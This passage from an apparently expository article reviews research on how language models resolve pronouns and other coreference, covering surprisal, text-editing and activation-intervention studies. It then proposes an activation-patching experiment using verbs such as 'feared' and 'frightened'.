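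Next-word probabilities gave a different result again. After "attached the engine to the boxcar and sent the", Qwen gave the name of the combined object an average probability of 19%, compared with 4.5% after "detached". The model's predictions therefore depend in some way on whether the two parts were joined, but the object it predicts after "the" may not be the one it takes "it" to mean. Dang and colleagues did not give the prompts to people, so we don't know how consistent human answers would have been. *Correct-Detect* (2025) separately compared people with models and found that people's answers changed markedly between ambiguous and unambiguous pronouns, while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 barely changed.

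In longer texts, a model may answer a question correctly without resolving the expression under study. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, used stories with widely separated references to the same object. In one, a mechanic kicks a metal chair and a much later sentence mentions "the metal furniture". Most of the expressions they studied were noun phrases like this one rather than pronouns. They measured each model's surprisal at the later phrase, which is $-\log_2 p$ for a word with probability $p$ and tends to be higher for words that people read slowly. They also asked a comprehension question about the earlier object.

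Zhang and colleagues varied the distance between the two phrases and whether the title drew attention to the object. Four of the five models showed the pattern of surprisal that human reading times would predict. Only GPT-2 XL showed the matching pattern in its answers, partly because two of the other models answered nearly every question correctly. None of the models showed the predicted surprisal when the story included a competing object, such as a wooden desk. With only 16 to 19 texts per experiment, the researchers ran no statistical tests.

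Neither measure isolates the link between "furniture" and "chair". Reading "chair" makes "furniture" more predictable whether or not the model connects them. And the model can answer the question "What piece of metal furniture did the mechanic kick out of frustration?" directly from the text that describes the kick.

### Changing the text or changing the activations

Researchers can also test whether links between mentions matter by removing them from the text. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, did this with GPT-2 and four sets of human reading times. They measured how much GPT-2's surprisal improved a statistical model of those times, and found that it generally helped most when GPT-2 could see 500 to 1,000 tokens of context. They then replaced every entity mentioned more than once with a pronoun, so one passage included "He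 leered at him", but they left the word being predicted unchanged.

At the longest context, replacing repeated mentions of entities with pronouns reduced GPT-2's contribution to predicting reading times by roughly 20% to 40%, depending on the dataset and measure. Replacing entities mentioned only once, which changed a similar number of tokens, generally caused a smaller loss, except in the dataset with very short texts. Repeated mentions therefore seem to matter, but the 20% to 40% loss is relative to the original text, and some of it comes from the pronoun substitution itself.

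The edit also changes more than coreference. In the same passage, changing "the tall buffalo hunter" to "he" hides who is walking towards the bar, but it also removes a phrase that would make words like "rifle" more predictable, so every later activation can change. An intervention could leave the text intact and block attention from later mentions of the hunter to earlier ones. If the fit to reading times fell by a similar amount, the connection between mentions would explain the drop better than the lost vocabulary. However, editing the text doesn't require guessing which heads make the connection, and it worked on whole documents, which few of the circuit studies have attempted.

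*The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models* (Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers, 2025) combines behavioural tests with changes to activations. In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", readers overwhelmingly take "she" to be Sally. If Mary asks her tutor instead, they prefer Mary. Readers seem to infer who is likely to have the information, since a fixed preference for the subject would pick Mary both times. The researchers set out to find which layers' activations affect these inferences in language models, to perturb those activations, and to track when a subject preference and more flexible inferences appear during training. Their abstract gives no results for the models.

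Such sentences suit interventions well, because both candidates are women and the word that distinguishes the two versions comes before the pronoun. Perturbing a layer would show only that the model needs it, possibly for general comprehension rather than for resolving the pronoun. Swapping activations between the "daughter" and "tutor" versions would be a more specific test.

### A proposed experiment

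Verbs that favour one person as the pronoun's referent allow a similar swap. This experiment is a proposal and has no results yet. The base input is "Nick feared Steve because he", where "he" is probably Steve. The source input is "Nick frightened Steve because he", where "he" is probably Nick. Unlike in the Winograd sentences, the informative word comes before the pronoun, so a left-to-right model could already have used it at "he".

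The experimenter would patch the residual stream at "he" from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time, and measure the effect with a continuation, a forced choice and a yes-no question. The experimenter would need many pairs of verbs.

Any question should come after the sentence, so that the activations at "he" are the same in all three formats and any disagreement between formats must arise later. Lam and colleagues put their questions first, so the model could have processed the pronoun differently in each format.

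For the forced choice, the experimenter would average over both orders of the names. For the yes-no format, the experimenter would ask about Nick and Steve separately and subtract one preference for "yes" from the other to cancel out a general tendency to agree.

One could compare the log probabilities of the continuations "was intimidating" and "was timid". Both inputs favour "intimidating", but it describes Nick in the source and Steve in the base. If the patch makes "he" refer to Nick in the base, "timid" should become more likely, since Nick is the one who is afraid there. A patch that merely copied the source's next words would still leave "intimidating" more likely, so the test is unusually hard to pass by accident. The recovery formula won't work here because it divides by the difference between the source and base runs, which would be nearly alike, so it is better to measure the raw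 change in the log probabilities.

| What moves towards Nick | What this would support |
|---|---|
| All three measures | The vector at "he" influences both ordinary prediction and explicit answers |
| Only the continuation | The model uses the vector to continue, but answers questions from other words, such as the verb |
| Only the two questions | The vector helps with explicit answers, while the continuation doesn't depend on it or the two phrases measure it badly |
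| The continuation and the forced choice | The yes-no format fails to express information that the model uses elsewhere |

Even if all three moved, the vector might not say who "he" is. It could carry only the verb, and later tokens might work out the referent as if the text had said "frightened". It could also identify Nick by name, by his place as the first person mentioned, or by his role as the person who causes fear. Three patches would separate these possibilities:

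| Source | Base | Verb | Name | Place | Role | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick frightened Steve because he | Nick feared Steve because he | Nick | Nick | Nick | Steve | Steve |
| Steve feared Nick because he | Nick feared Steve because he | Steve | Nick | Steve | Steve | Steve |
| Mary frightened Steve because he | Nick frightened Steve because he | Nick | Steve | Steve | Steve | Nick |

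Each column has a different combination of answers, so the three results together would identify which kind of information the patch transferred, provided that one kind dominates. The patch from the sentence about Mary matters most for coreference because that sentence has the same verb and pronoun as the base and differs only in the referent, since Mary can't be "he". If this patch shifted the answer to Steve, the verb could not be the cause. The shift could still come from a signal that the first person mentioned is a woman, which would rule out Nick without indicating Steve.

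The experiment would need several controls. The unpatched model must first show the verb's bias in the prompt format being tested, since a model that always answers "Nick", as GPT-4o nearly did in the forced choice, shows no effect of the verb to explain. Copying the base's own vector back into place should change nothing. Swapping vectors between verbs with the same bias, such as "frightened" and "scared", should also change nothing. Patching in a vector from an unrelated sentence would show how much the answer changes simply because the patch disrupts the model's processing. Finally, replacing the vector at the verb in an early layer should have a large effect, because it amounts to replacing the word. If it doesn't, the measure is too insensitive to detect anything at "he".

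Even with all these controls, a null result at "he" would have several possible explanations. The model may not link the pronoun to anyone until it has processed more of the sentence, since later words can overturn the reading the verb favors. In "Nick frightened Steve because he startles easily", for example, "he" is Steve. Alternatively, the model may make the link at "he", but later tokens may also attend directly to the verb and the names, overriding the patch. To test for this, the experimenter could also block attention from the later tokens to the verb and see whether the patch then works. The patch may also be at the wrong layer. If it is too early, information from the verb has not yet reached "he", and if it is too late, few layers remain in which later tokens can read the patched state. Finally, as the table shows, a patch that transferred only the role would leave the main pair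 unchanged.

### What behavioural tests do better

The proposal requires an open model. Even an old, small one may be enough for the continuation, because *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) confirmed that GPT-2 assigns lower surprisal to a pronoun that fits the verb's bias. Behavioural tests also work on models whose activations are not public. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT completed "Gary scared Anna because" and "Gary feared Anna because". It referred to Anna more often after "feared", as people do, and the names' different genders made its choice easy to identify.

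Prompting studies can also use natural text. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares language models with trained annotators at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural in natural examples, including recent uses that are still rare. Natural examples can reverse a conclusion drawn from constructed ones. When Porada compared a prompted Llama 3.1 70B with a specialised coreference system, Llama was more accurate on most Winograd-style datasets, but the specialised system was better at pronouns from ordinary text. Nearly all the interventions on pronouns have used templates, so the mechanisms they found may not be the ones that matter most in other text.

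Behavioural tests are also easier to extend to other languages, and their results determine what an intervention in each language should look for. In *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021), English and Chinese models favoured pronouns that fit the verb's bias, as in "Lavender frightened Kate because she", but Spanish and Italian models did so very little, if at all. Patching the activation at "he" between sentences with "frightened" and "feared" makes sense if the model treats the two verbs differently. Otherwise, the experimenter would first have to find out why the bias is missing, or whether the test failed to reveal it.
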